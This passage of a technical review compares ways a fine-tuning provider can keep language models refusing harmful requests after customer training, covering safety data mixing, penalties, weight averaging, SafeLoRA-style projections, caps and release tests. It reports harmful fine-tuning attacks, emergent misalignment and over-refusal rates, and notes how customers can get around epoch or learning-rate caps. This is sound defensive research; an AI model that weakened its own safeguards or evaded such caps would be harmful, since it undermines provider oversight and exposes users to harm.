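|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, database queries | 1.5% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summaries | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 23.6% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, summaries | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

Task scores changed by no more than 0.3 points. On GPT-4.1, through OpenAI's API, training on database queries left a harmful response rate of 12.4%, and the repair lowered it to 0.0%. That run used ten safety examples, the minimum the API accepts.

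Zhang and colleagues explain the result by comparing gradients. The gradient from one general refusal points in much the same directions as the average gradient over all 256 of their safety examples, so one example can replace many. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models still recognize harmful requests and need only a little training to start refusing them again.

The content of the safety example mattered. After an attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 harmful examples, repairing the model with a general refusal cut the harmful response rate from 95.2% to between 0.0% and 0.3%, while a refusal about malware cut it only to 16.4%. Wang and colleagues had found that covering every category of harm worked best, but they mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data rather than repairing the model afterward.

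A repair that trains the model only on refusals after customer training has to be short, because adding more examples did little to improve safety and noticeably lowered task performance. The repair gives the model no practice at the customer's task, whereas mixing keeps customer data in the same run.

The same researchers compared their repair with two mixing methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, after training on database queries.

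| Method | Harmful response rate | Task score | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data only | 15.4% | 99.4 | – |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 94.3 | 0.20 |
| BackdoorAlign | 6.9% | 91.5 | 0.21 |
| One example afterward | 0.0% | 99.4 | 0.02 |

BackdoorAlign did worse on both safety and task performance here than in its developers' own tests. Researchers comparing a new method with older ones usually tune their own more carefully, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

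A harmful response rate of zero could also mean that the model refuses too much. The repair left Mistral and Qwen with lower harmful response rates than they had before customer training, so it did more than restore their original behavior. Their scores on the customer's tasks held up, but those tasks contain few harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse.

### Guarding against over-refusal

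Over-refusal is easier to judge by comparison with the starting model. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 78% of the 50 harmless XSTest prompts that Eiras and colleagues used. It refused fewer after training with safety examples, although format-matched examples generally led to more refusals than ordinary ones. A customer who complains about over-refusal may therefore be seeing caution that the starting model already had and that mixing preserved.

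Bianchi and colleagues suspect that over-refusal happens because the training data lack harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A provider could test this by adding such requests, with normal answers, alongside the refusals. For example, safety data that include a refusal to explain how to poison a neighbor could also include a helpful answer about killing weeds.

Refusals are a particular problem for customers whose models output only labels or code, because software that expects one of five labels can't use a written refusal. This matters little if the model refuses only requests unrelated to its task. But a company that trains a model to sort abusive messages will regularly send it harmful text, and safety examples could teach the model to refuse to label it. The tasks in these experiments (math, database queries, summaries and general knowledge) don't test this case. The provider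 would need to measure refusals on the customer's held-out examples, and might have to include safety examples that show the model labeling harmful text correctly.

### Who should write the safe answers?

The wording of the safe answers determines what the model learns to say, and vague answers seem to work poorly. Bianchi and colleagues tested a chat model whose training data included many evasive answers, such as claiming not to understand the question. Its answers to malicious instructions scored 1.65 for harmfulness, compared with 1.22 for their LLaMA model trained with 500 clear safety examples. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

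Flat refusals are poor safety examples for models like GPT-5 that also give partial answers, because a few hundred of them could push such a model back toward refusing outright. Most of the experiments above wouldn't detect this change, because they use safety examples that are mostly refusals and then count refusals or harmful answers.

The provider could avoid much of this problem by having the starting model answer the harmful requests itself. Those answers, including any partial ones, would show exactly the behavior the provider wants to preserve. Fraser and colleagues found that a model loses much less safety when it trains on its own answers, which suggests that such examples would also change the model very little. Wang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat write the safe answers for its own training. Zhang and colleagues used refusals from Llama-2-7B-Chat too, but also used them to repair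 Mistral and Qwen, which may partly explain why those two models became more cautious than they were originally.

Having the starting model answer the harmful requests also makes it easier to keep the data current. Safety examples reflect the provider's policy when they were written. Wang and colleagues' 11 categories, which come from OpenAI's and Meta's 2023 policies, include political campaigning and tailored financial advice. If a provider later permits some of these uses, old examples will still train new models to refuse them. The same conflict arises when a provider grants one customer an exception, as AWS does when it loosens moderation for approved customers. A provider can instead store the harmful requests, have each new starting model answer them, and leave out the categories a customer has permission for. Models that customers have already trained will still follow the old policy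 until someone retrains them.

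## Do penalties and weight averaging that keep the model near its starting point work?

Regularization changes the training rule so that the model stays near its starting point while it learns the customer's task. Most versions add a penalty to the customer's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{customer}} + \lambda\, D(\theta, \theta_0)$$

Here θ₀ is the starting model's weights, *D* measures how far the model has moved from them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Simple penalties on the size of weight changes have done little to preserve refusals. Penalties on changes in behavior have generally worked better, although they can stop a model from learning an unusual task. A provider can also average the fine-tuned weights with the starting weights or remove part of the weight change, but the results vary widely between models.

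### Distance between weights

The simplest measure of distance is the L2 penalty, which adds up the squared change in every weight:

$$D = \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

Kim and colleagues tested this penalty on Llama-2-7B-Chat. After training on Dolly, the penalty lowered the harmful response rate from 15.96% to 14.42% and the MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 3.81. After training on Alpaca, the harmful response rate was 18.46% with or without the penalty, but the penalty lowered the MT-Bench score from 4.98 to 4.13. They don't report the penalty's strength, λ, so a different value might work better, but this one already made the models less useful.

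One likely reason for the poor result is that the penalty treats all weights alike. If refusals depend on a few sensitive directions, as Springer and colleagues assume, a penalty strong enough to protect those directions also restricts the changes the model needs to learn the task.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to fix this by penalizing changes more heavily in the weights that matter most for safety:

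$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

*F*ᵢ estimates how sensitive the safety loss is to weight *i*. Alssum and colleagues compared EWC with other methods from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They safety-trained the pre-trained Llama 2 7B themselves on 5,000 refusals of harmful requests and 5,000 answers to harmless requests that look harmful. They then trained LoRA adapters on harmless data for math, sentiment or coding, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers to three sets of harmful requests.

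EWC lowered the harmful response rate after math training from 66.0% to 44.8%. After coding training, it lowered the rate from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the share of coding problems solved also fell, from 20.7% to 8.5%. The 66.0% rate after math training without EWC suggests that this homemade safety training was more fragile than a commercial model's. Lyu and colleagues measured a rate of only 11.00% on one of the same test sets after training Meta's own chat model on the same kind of math problems.

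Lisa, which alternates between safety data and customer data, adds a proximal term to each stretch of training:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{switch}} \rVert^2$$

θ with the subscript "switch" is the weights at the end of the previous stretch, so neither kind of data can pull the model far before the other takes over. When 10% of the customer's examples were harmful, Lisa kept the harmful response rate between 1.2% and 6.6% in Alssum and colleagues' tests. Plain mixing of safety examples gave 5.8% to 7.2%, so the safety data probably did most of the work.

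A model can learn to give harmful answers even when its weights stay close to their starting point. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far its weights could move. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance from the starting weights stayed at about 0.9. Ordinary training on a harmless task moved the weights more than twice as far. A distance limit could work better with harmless data, which doesn't reward harmful answers, but Kim and colleagues' results on Dolly and Alpaca give little reason to expect this.

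### Distance in behavior

Two models can have different weights and still give the same answers. Some penalties therefore compare the models' outputs, most often with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each token position in the training data, it compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token *v*:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(v)}$$

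The divergence is 0 when the two models agree and grows as the new model assigns more probability to tokens that were unlikely under the starting model. With LoRA, the provider can get the starting model's probabilities by switching the adapter off and running the same text again. This needs little extra memory but adds a second pass through the model at every training step.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this penalty and several other methods that a provider could run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code and bad legal, medical or security advice. They asked it unrelated open-ended questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. This measures emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior beyond a narrow training task, rather than whether the model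 refuses harmful requests.

They also trained the model on two harmless tasks that it couldn't do at first. One was algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The other was answering questions about Faroese passages. The first column below averages the four harmful datasets, and the second averages the three swapped versions of the algebra task.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Swapped algebra correct | Faroese questions correct |
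|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.3% | 44.6% |
| Penalty on internal activity | 18.8% | 34.0% | 39.5% |
| "Evil" direction added in training | 0.8% | 35.3% | 48.8% |
| "Evil" system prompt in training | 11.5% | 35.6% | 43.0% |
| Selected general examples mixed in | 1.0% | 35.7% | 40.3% |

The KL penalty removed over 90% of the misaligned answers but completely stopped the model from learning the swapped algebra. It did not hurt performance on the Faroese task, perhaps because the model could copy those answers from the passage. A customer with an unusual task could therefore pay for a job that teaches the model nothing, while most others notice no difference.

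According to the formula, the model should still have learned the answer, provided that training averaged both loss terms over tokens in the same way. Suppose the starting model gives the right token a probability of 0.0001. With their λ of 0.1, the combined loss is lowest when that probability reaches about 0.89. The model may have failed to learn because the penalty was stronger in practice than 0.1 suggests, or because it slowed learning too much for a single epoch.

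In a reinforcement learning experiment, stronger KL penalties reduced the model's gains from training. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on math problems, which raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty. Accuracy reached 87.7% with a penalty strength of 0.1 and 78.3% with 0.3. With a strength of 1.0, it fell to 61.3%, below where it started.

In the two "evil" methods, the provider instead supplies the bad trait during training, through an internal signal or a system prompt, so that the weights change less in that direction. The internal signal worked very well in supervised training. In the math experiment, though, it left accuracy at 66.0% when weak and 38.3% when strong, so a provider couldn't use it safely for every kind of job.

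Kaczér and colleagues prefer the last method in the table, which adds 5% more data. They scored each candidate example by how much worse deliberately misaligned models predict its answer than the aligned model does:

$$s = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. They kept the highest-scoring examples but filtered out refusals, which had made the model less coherent. The scoring is a one-time cost for each starting model. On a 32-billion-parameter model, however, this method left 4.5% of answers misaligned and the KL penalty 2.8%, compared with 30.3% after ordinary training. All of these supervised results come from single runs.

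### Protecting the first tokens

Since safety training mostly affects the opening of an answer, a provider could restrict changes there and leave the rest free. Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper on shallow safety alignment proposed this loss:

$$L = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Each token has its own β, high near the start of the answer and low later. As a token becomes more probable than it was in the starting model, the loss pushes its probability up less, and a high β makes the push weaken sooner. For example, once a token's probability has doubled, the push falls to 40% of its ordinary strength at a β of 2, but only to about 97% at a β of 0.1.

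Lu and colleagues tested this first-token loss under the name DeepAlign on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained for 20 epochs on four tasks, with 10% harmful examples in the data, and used a moderation model to judge the answers. On average, the loss reduced the harmful response rate from 70.7% to 25.1%.

The effect on the customer's task varied. Accuracy fell by less than two points on two classification tasks and rose from 82.8% to 88.0% in math. On AlpacaEval, which compares general answers with those of a reference model, the win rate dropped from 43.9% to 33.6%, a difference of about 11 of the 105 test prompts. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training loss hurts classification because the whole answer is one protected token. A provider could switch the protection off for one-word tasks but would lose the safety benefit.

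### Comparing the models on harmful requests

The KL and first-token penalties act on the customer's data, which may contain nothing like a harmful request. The provider can instead store some harmful requests and check the model against them during training. Dark experience replay (DER), another method in Alssum and colleagues' comparison, also stores the starting model's raw scores for each possible next token, called logits, and penalizes any change in them:

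$$L = L_{\text{customer}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{stored requests}}\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2$$

This resembles safety data mixing, but the model has to reproduce the starting model's full set of scores, not just the wording of a refusal.

Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) uses the stored examples to correct each training step. It computes the gradient *g* on the customer's data and the gradient $g_s$ on the safety data. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

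$$g \leftarrow g - \frac{g \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}\, g_s$$

The corrected step then shouldn't raise the safety loss, at least when the step is small. The correction requires a second gradient computation at each step.

Alssum and colleagues compared both with learning without forgetting (LwF), which penalizes changes in the model's last-layer activity on the customer's data. Each cell gives the harmful response rate after training on harmless data, then the score on the customer's task.

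| Method | Math | Sentiment | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |

All three methods prevented nearly all the damage. The two that used safety data did better than LwF on every safety measure and usually on the task too, but they still lowered math scores by two to three points, or about 11 to 14 of the 500 test problems.

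Kim and colleagues found a larger downside to A-GEM. On Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on Dolly, it cut harmful answers to direct requests to 0.58%, but compliance with harmless prompts fell from 80.48% to 67.62%. The safety data may explain part of the difference, because Alssum and colleagues drew theirs from a collection that includes harmless requests resembling harmful ones.

It isn't clear that DER is worth the trouble compared with plain mixing. With 10% harmful examples in the customer's data, harmful response rates on the three tasks were 2.3%, 5.9% and 1.7% with DER and 5.8%, 6.4% and 7.2% with plain mixing. Task scores were almost equal. Alssum and colleagues didn't run plain mixing on harmless data, so the two methods can't be compared in the case that matters most to a provider with ordinary customers.

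DER also made models refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. After training on the partly harmful data, DER models refused 8.9% to 16.1% of these requests, LwF models 1.4% to 3.0%, and ordinarily trained models about 1%. Without the starting model's rate, we can't tell how much of this over-refusal is new.

Lu and colleagues' own method, safety bottleneck regularization, needs very few stored requests. It penalizes changes in the last layer's activity at the end of each harmful request *x′*, just before the model begins its answer:

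$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert h_\theta(x'_k) - h_{\theta_0}(x'_k) \rVert^2$$

With *K* = 8 stored requests, the average harmful response rate in the four-task test was 5.7%, task scores were about the same as after ordinary training, and the training overhead was 7%. Even a single stored request lowered the rate from 67.8% to about 6% on one task. Lu and colleagues explain this by showing that the model's activity for different harmful requests forms a tight cluster, so keeping the activity for one request from shifting also limits the shift for nearby requests.

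That activity determines the first token of the answer, so the method mainly protects the start of a refusal. A user who could supply the first words of a harmful answer might still get the rest. Harmless requests that look harmful might also lie near the protected cluster, and the tests of ordinary task performance wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing them.

### Averaging with the starting weights

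Kim and colleagues got their best results from an exponential moving average of the weights, which requires no safety data. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it cut the harmful response rate from 15.96% to 2.70% after training on Dolly and from 18.46% to 3.08% after training on Alpaca. The MT-Bench score barely changed for Dolly and rose from 4.98 to 5.38 for Alpaca. The results below are from a broader set of tests after training on Dolly, with ordinary training listed first and the moving average second.

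| Test | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests | 15.96% → 2.50% | 63.46% → 3.08% | 49.04% → 1.54% |
| Harmful answers to disguised requests | 57.50% → 37.25% | 83.10% → 70.55% | 79.95% → 49.35% |
| Compliance with harmless prompts | 80.48% → 80.00% | 88.57% → 87.62% | 82.86% → 78.57% |

Unlike tuned training settings, the moving average left compliance with harmless prompts almost unchanged for Llama and Qwen. It protected much less against disguised requests.

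The formula that Kim and colleagues give can't account for these results. It keeps a running average alongside the ordinary weights:

$$\theta_{\text{avg},t} = \eta\,\theta_{\text{avg},t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

η is 0.1 in the description of the experiment, but the same results appear under 0.25 in a later comparison. Even with 0.25, the starting weights' share of the average after *t* steps is 0.25 to the power *t*, or about one millionth after ten steps. The average trails ordinary training by only a third of a step, so the resulting model should be almost identical to the ordinary fine-tuned one.

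Kim and colleagues say that the average retains safety knowledge from the starting model. That would make sense if the software mixed the starting weights themselves back into the model after each step $u_t$:

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta)(\theta_{t-1} + u_t) + \eta\,\theta_0$$

Each step would then move the model forward, and each mix would pull it back by a fraction η of its distance from the start. If every step were the same, the model would settle at a distance of (1 − η)/η steps, or three steps when η is 0.25. Mixing only every *k* steps would multiply that distance by *k*. The last column below applies this calculation to the settings that Kim and colleagues tested on Dolly.

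| η | Averaging | Harmful response rate | MT-Bench | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Every step | 0.0% | 3.29 | 1.5 steps |
| 0.25 | Every step | 2.70% | 4.33 | 3 steps |
| 0.25 | Every 5 steps | 12.12% | 3.56 | 15 steps |
| 0.25 | Every 10 steps | 12.69% | 3.51 | 30 steps |
| 0.01 | Every step | 10.19% | 4.00 | 99 steps |

The harmful response rate mostly rises with the calculated distance, as expected if the model is repeatedly pulled toward its starting weights. Averaging less often protected the model less, whereas under the printed formula it would make the average lag further behind and so, if anything, protect the model more.

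However, the MT-Bench scores don't fit this pull toward the starting point. A model only 1.5 steps away should score close to the original Llama-2-7B-Chat's leaderboard score of 6.27, but it scored 3.29. The two scores came from different judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The paper doesn't make clear which calculation produced the good results, so a provider should reproduce them before relying on the method.

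A simpler option is to merge the two models once, after training:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{tuned}} + a\,\theta_0$$

Kim and colleagues also averaged the fine-tuned weights with the starting weights. Giving the starting weights a share *a* of 0.5 apparently brought the harmful response rate below 3%, with little change in the MT-Bench score. For a LoRA model, this averaging is the same as multiplying the finished adapter by 1 − *a*, so a provider could make several versions of a customer's model without further training and test each for safety and task performance. But the MT-Bench score doesn't measure how much of a newly learned skill remains when the adapter is halved.

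More elaborate merging hasn't done better. Alssum and colleagues tested MagMax, which compares each weight's change from safety training with its total change after customer training and keeps the larger one. With MagMax, the harmful response rate was 16.0% after math training, and the share of coding problems solved fell from 20.7% to 14.6%.

### Removing part of the customer's update

Projection methods keep some directions of the customer's update and remove or shrink others. SafeLoRA estimates the safe directions from the difference between a model before and after its assistant and safety training:

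$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

After the customer's training, the method projects each matrix's update ΔW onto the directions in *V*. It replaces ΔW with the projected update *P*ΔW if the two differ by more than a set threshold, and otherwise keeps ΔW. This requires no safety data or extra training, but it does require the base model, which the provider normally has and customers may not.

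Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA on four models and four harmless tasks. For both LoRA and SafeLoRA, the table shows the version with the highest task accuracy. Each cell gives the LoRA result, then the SafeLoRA result, in percent. "Harm" is the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 labeled unsafe.

| Task | Measure | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | Accuracy | 35.78 → 32.68 | 68.46 → 67.78 | 72.78 → 79.08 | 76.80 → 81.58 |
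| | Harm | 11.23 → 7.23 | 6.93 → 3.18 | 8.46 → 6.94 | 7.03 → 5.86 |
| Science10k | Accuracy | 55.40 → 47.40 | 74.07 → 69.93 | 75.27 → 76.80 | 77.73 → 75.93 |
| | Harm | 10.76 → 8.27 | 3.62 → 6.72 | 14.15 → 8.31 | 5.71 → 9.74 |
| ARC | Accuracy | 68.64 → 67.61 | 85.60 → 85.60 | 86.89 → 85.86 | 91.00 → 91.77 |
| | Harm | 10.65 → 4.77 | 6.51 → 5.17 | 48.74 → 5.75 | 35.76 → 18.62 |
| BoolQ | Accuracy | 87.31 → 86.56 | 90.81 → 90.69 | 90.06 → 89.94 | 91.31 → 90.94 |
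| | Harm | 17.14 → 17.12 | 7.78 → 10.02 | 5.18 → 5.21 | 7.10 → 8.16 |

For Llama 8B on GSM8k, SafeLoRA more than halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. On Science10k, it lowered the same model's accuracy by about four points and nearly doubled the harmful answers. Harm fell by more than one point in ten of the 16 combinations, and rose by more than one point in four of them. The large drops in harm for Qwen on ARC partly reflect Llama Guard's errors on one-letter answers, because SafeLoRA also made the models' answers more coherent.

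Choosing the safest version instead of the most accurate one can greatly reduce accuracy. For Llama 8B on GSM8k, it would lower harm from 3.18% to 2.50% but also lower accuracy from 67.78% to 49.73%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the projection's effect, since the most accurate LoRA and SafeLoRA models may come from different epochs or adapter ranks. But the results may be uneven because the difference *V* contains everything the model learned between the two versions, including how to follow instructions and format answers. Projecting onto it can keep changes that weaken refusals and discard ones that the customer's task needs.

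SaLoRA finds the directions from harmful requests instead. Li and colleagues run about 300 of them, with safe responses, through each layer of the starting model. They take the main directions *U* of the layer's output and pass the adapter's output through a fixed matrix that removes those directions:

$$C = I - UU^{\top}$$

The adapter then can't write to the directions the layer uses most for harmful requests. Another method, AsFT, works during training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe it as keeping each gradient update in line with the same kind of difference between base and aligned models that SafeLoRA uses.

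Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, shrink the doubtful parts of an update rather than removing them. They split the finished LoRA update into four blocks, according to whether its inputs and outputs lie within the main directions of *V*. They keep the block for which both do and multiply each of the others by

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1 + E_b / E_{\text{ref}}}$$

$E_b$ is the block's squared size, and $E_{\text{ref}}$ is the squared size of the fully aligned block plus 5% of the total. A block with $E_b = E_{\text{ref}}$ shrinks by half, and a doubtful block that contains nearly the whole update shrinks by about 95%.

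They trained two models on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. Each cell gives the average score for following instructions, then the share of harmful requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.6% / 2.7% | 76.5% / 2.5% |
| LoRA | 83.0% / 60.6% | 84.4% / 48.9% |
| SafeLoRA | 80.9% / 62.1% | 85.1% / 4.0% |
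| SaLoRA | 81.6% / 40.6% | 85.0% / 54.6% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% / 1.7% | 85.8% / 1.4% |

SafeLoRA worked on Gemma but failed on Llama with the same threshold. SaLoRA did poorly on both, though this version used 64 safety samples rather than about 300. CSULoRA did best on safety, but it lowered task performance by almost four points on Llama. It didn't lower task performance on Gemma.

These are single runs by CSULoRA's developers, who didn't compare it with simply merging the tuned and starting weights. CSULoRA also shrinks most of the update, so that comparison would show whether choosing the directions helps at all. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that their safety directions are only a proxy, and they cite researchers who question whether such directions are separate from other abilities.

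When the training data are harmful, a projection that blocks a few known directions may not be enough, because it leaves many others open. Lu and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters in which one of the two matrices was random and frozen, so each adapter could change a layer only in response to one random feature of the layer's input. Training these adapters on harmful data restored harmful answers in every trial.

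### How long does the protection last?

Most tests stop after one to five epochs. Lu and colleagues trained for up to 50 epochs on data that included harmful examples. Some earlier defenses failed by epoch 5. The harmful response rate passed 30% within ten epochs for the methods they examined, but their own method remained effective for all 50.

Lu and colleagues' results for Lisa conflict with Alssum and colleagues'. In both studies, 10% of the customer's data was harmful, but Lisa's harmful response rate was 40% to 59% in Lu and colleagues' study and below 7% in the other. Longer training doesn't readily explain the gap. Lu and colleagues' 20-epoch runs used 1,000 examples or fewer, so the model was trained on harmful examples at most 2,000 times, over about 625 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. In Alssum and colleagues' math runs, it was trained on them about 1,500 times, over about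 3,000 steps at a peak learning rate five times higher. The studies also used different models, judges and safety data, any of which could matter more than the number of epochs.

A larger share of harmful data can also make a defense fail. When Alssum and colleagues raised the share from 10% to 30% in the math task, the harmful response rate rose from 2.3% to 4.8% with DER and from 1.8% to 7.1% with Lisa. With LwF, the rate rose from 2.7% at a 10% share to 55.6% at 20%. LwF holds the model's internal activity steady on whatever data the customer uploads, which does little to protect safety behavior when much of that data is harmful. The size of the LwF increase is uncertain because the main results list identical harmful response rates for LwF on harmless data and on data with 10% harmful examples in all three tasks, so one set may be a copying error.

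A-GEM, which had worked well on harmless data, reached 16.6% in math and 15.0% in sentiment when only 10% of the training examples were harmful. Harmful examples oppose the stored refusals, so the customer's gradient conflicts with the safety gradient far more often than in an ordinary fine-tuning job.

Lu and colleagues' long runs don't show that protection would fade in the same way on harmless data. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on harmless data without any defense, safety often recovered in later epochs. Either way, a three-epoch experiment isn't enough to choose a defense if customers can train for 20 epochs.

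## Which settings can a provider enforce without hurting legitimate customers?

A setting that preserves refusals in an experiment can still be a bad rule for a fine-tuning service. A provider needs rules that it can apply to every job, even one with ten examples, and that customers can't undo by editing their file or starting another job. The rules should work without anyone reading the customer's data, which may be confidential. They should also add little computing time and cause little over-refusal or loss of task performance. A learning-rate cap, a small share of safety data and a release test come closest to meeting these conditions, but each causes trouble for some honest customers.

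### How the settings compare

The table applies these conditions to each setting. It leaves out the condition about reading data because the only measure that fails it is rewriting safety examples to match the format of the customer's data. "Thin" means the evidence comes from one or two studies, or that studies disagree.

| Setting | Works on every job? | Can the customer undo it? | Main cost to honest customers | Evidence |
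|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate cap | Yes, with a separate cap for LoRA | Partly, by running more jobs | Lower scores on hard tasks, or longer training | Fair, but only for models up to 14 billion parameters |
| Minimum batch size | No, small files can't fill a large batch | Partly, by repeating examples | Too few steps on small datasets | Thin |
| Epoch cap | Yes | Yes, by repeating examples or running more jobs | Undertrained models on small datasets | Thin |
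| Adapter-rank cap | LoRA jobs only | Not within one job | Up to about four points of accuracy | Thin |
| Slower training for sensitive layers | Yes, once the provider has found the layers | No | Up to twice the training time | Thin |
| Safety data mixing | Yes, with a minimum number of examples | Only by adding data that works against it | Over-refusal, especially in classifiers | Fair for refusals, thin for over-refusal |
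| Penalty on weight changes | Yes | No | Lower general quality | Thin, and mostly negative |
| KL penalty on the customer's data | Yes | No | Can stop a model from learning an unusual task | Thin |
| Penalty on changes in response to stored harmful requests | Yes | No | Up to three points in math, and some over-refusal | Thin |
| Shrinking the finished update | Yes | Partly, by training harder | Loss of new skills, of unknown size | Thin |
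| Release test | Yes | Partly, by trying again | Delays and wrongly blocked models | Depends on the test |

An epoch cap is the easiest to get around. A rank cap is harder to evade but hasn't reliably protected refusals. Customers can't remove a penalty, since it is part of the provider's software, but the evidence for it comes from a handful of experiments. There is more evidence for the learning-rate cap and safety data. A release test checks the finished model, no matter which settings produced it.

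### Defaults, caps, hidden additions and tests

A provider can offer a low learning rate as a default or enforce it as a cap. A default hardly inconveniences customers, because anyone who needs a different value can choose it. It also protects the many customers who leave every setting on "auto" and don't want to weaken refusals.

A default does less to preserve safety behavior when customers tune their settings. AWS advises Nova Forge customers to try half the default, the default and twice the default for each setting they want to optimize. A customer who judges the results only by task performance will keep the best-scoring value, regardless of its effect on refusals. A cap at twice the default would allow all three values and still rule out extreme ones. AWS's caps on Bedrock are much higher than twice the default.

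Hidden additions are measures that the customer neither chooses nor sees, such as safety examples, penalties or slower training for some layers. They protect customers who wouldn't have thought to ask for them, and they stay in place even if a customer changes every visible setting. But because customers don't know about these measures, they can't weigh the drawbacks.

Mixing in a large share of the provider's data can considerably reduce the customer's gains from fine-tuning. AWS's *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026) shows this for data mixing that the customer chooses. Full fine-tuning on customer feedback alone raised a Nova model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 17 points, but cut its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 0.75 to 0.47. When AWS's own data made up a quarter of the mix, MMLU accuracy stayed at 0.74, but the F1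 score rose by only 12 points. A company that wants a general assistant would probably accept the smaller F1 gain, but one that only wants to sort feedback might not. AWS's share of the mix was many times larger than a typical share of safety examples and covered general skills, so these results don't show how a 3% safety share would affect performance on the customer's task.

Testing the finished model before release lets the provider be less strict about everything else. If the model still refuses harmful requests, it doesn't matter that the customer used a high learning rate. The provider can save its more burdensome measures for models that fail. But the customer gets the result only after training finishes, and the test can miss harms it doesn't cover.

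### Customers who need larger changes

Teaching a model a new language or field may require changing it more than a strict cap allows. AWS's guide advises against supervised fine-tuning for new facts or jargon and recommends continued pre-training instead. The smallest amount of raw text it lists for this kind of work is a billion tokens. Speakers of a small language may not have that much text and would then be left with supervised fine-tuning.

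A release test can also be unfair to such customers. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless instructions in Kashmiri. The model then sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, but its answers weren't especially helpful or coherent. A test that counts missing refusals would block this model, but one that measures whether the answers would help someone do harm might let it through.

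Building content classifiers is an ordinary business use of fine-tuning, but the training data must contain the material the classifier is meant to detect. AWS's *Customizing text content moderation with Amazon Nova* reports that such training takes about an hour, costs $55 and improves F1 scores by 4.2% to 9.2%. A provider's check on training data can stop the job before it starts, as Ayala (2025) describes in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*. Microsoft had already approved Ayala's organization to change its content filters, but the job failed because the check found violence in the data, apparently in 70 examples. The organization couldn't remove them because the classifier needed them.

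A provider could have customers who train classifiers declare their labels in advance, then block any other output when the model runs. A model that can only answer "violent" or "not violent" can't explain how to build a bomb, so it would not need added safety examples, which could teach it to refuse.

Other customers want fewer refusals. AWS's *Teaching models to forget* gives the example of a security team that asks for a sample phishing email to train its colleagues and gets a refusal. AWS says that better prompts can't fully solve this, because safety training has built the refusals into the model's weights. A poison control center that needs frank answers about lethal doses could face the same problem. The more effectively a measure preserves refusals, the less useful fine-tuning is to these customers.

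### Two kinds of exception

The provider could raise the learning rate cap automatically when a customer asks and rely on the release test, because a request for a higher learning rate isn't a request for permission to produce harmful content. This would help the Kashmiri project without making its developers justify themselves to a sales representative.

A request for fewer refusals needs a human decision about who is asking and why. AWS reviews such requests for its Nova models and, according to *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), grants them only for approved business uses. Customers apply through their account manager and can loosen the rules on security alone, on the other three categories together, or on all four. These options are coarse, so a game studio that needs to discuss weapons would also get looser rules on nudity and bias. AWS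 also tells public-sector customers that some restrictions are absolute, while a provider can lift others through an approval or exception process.

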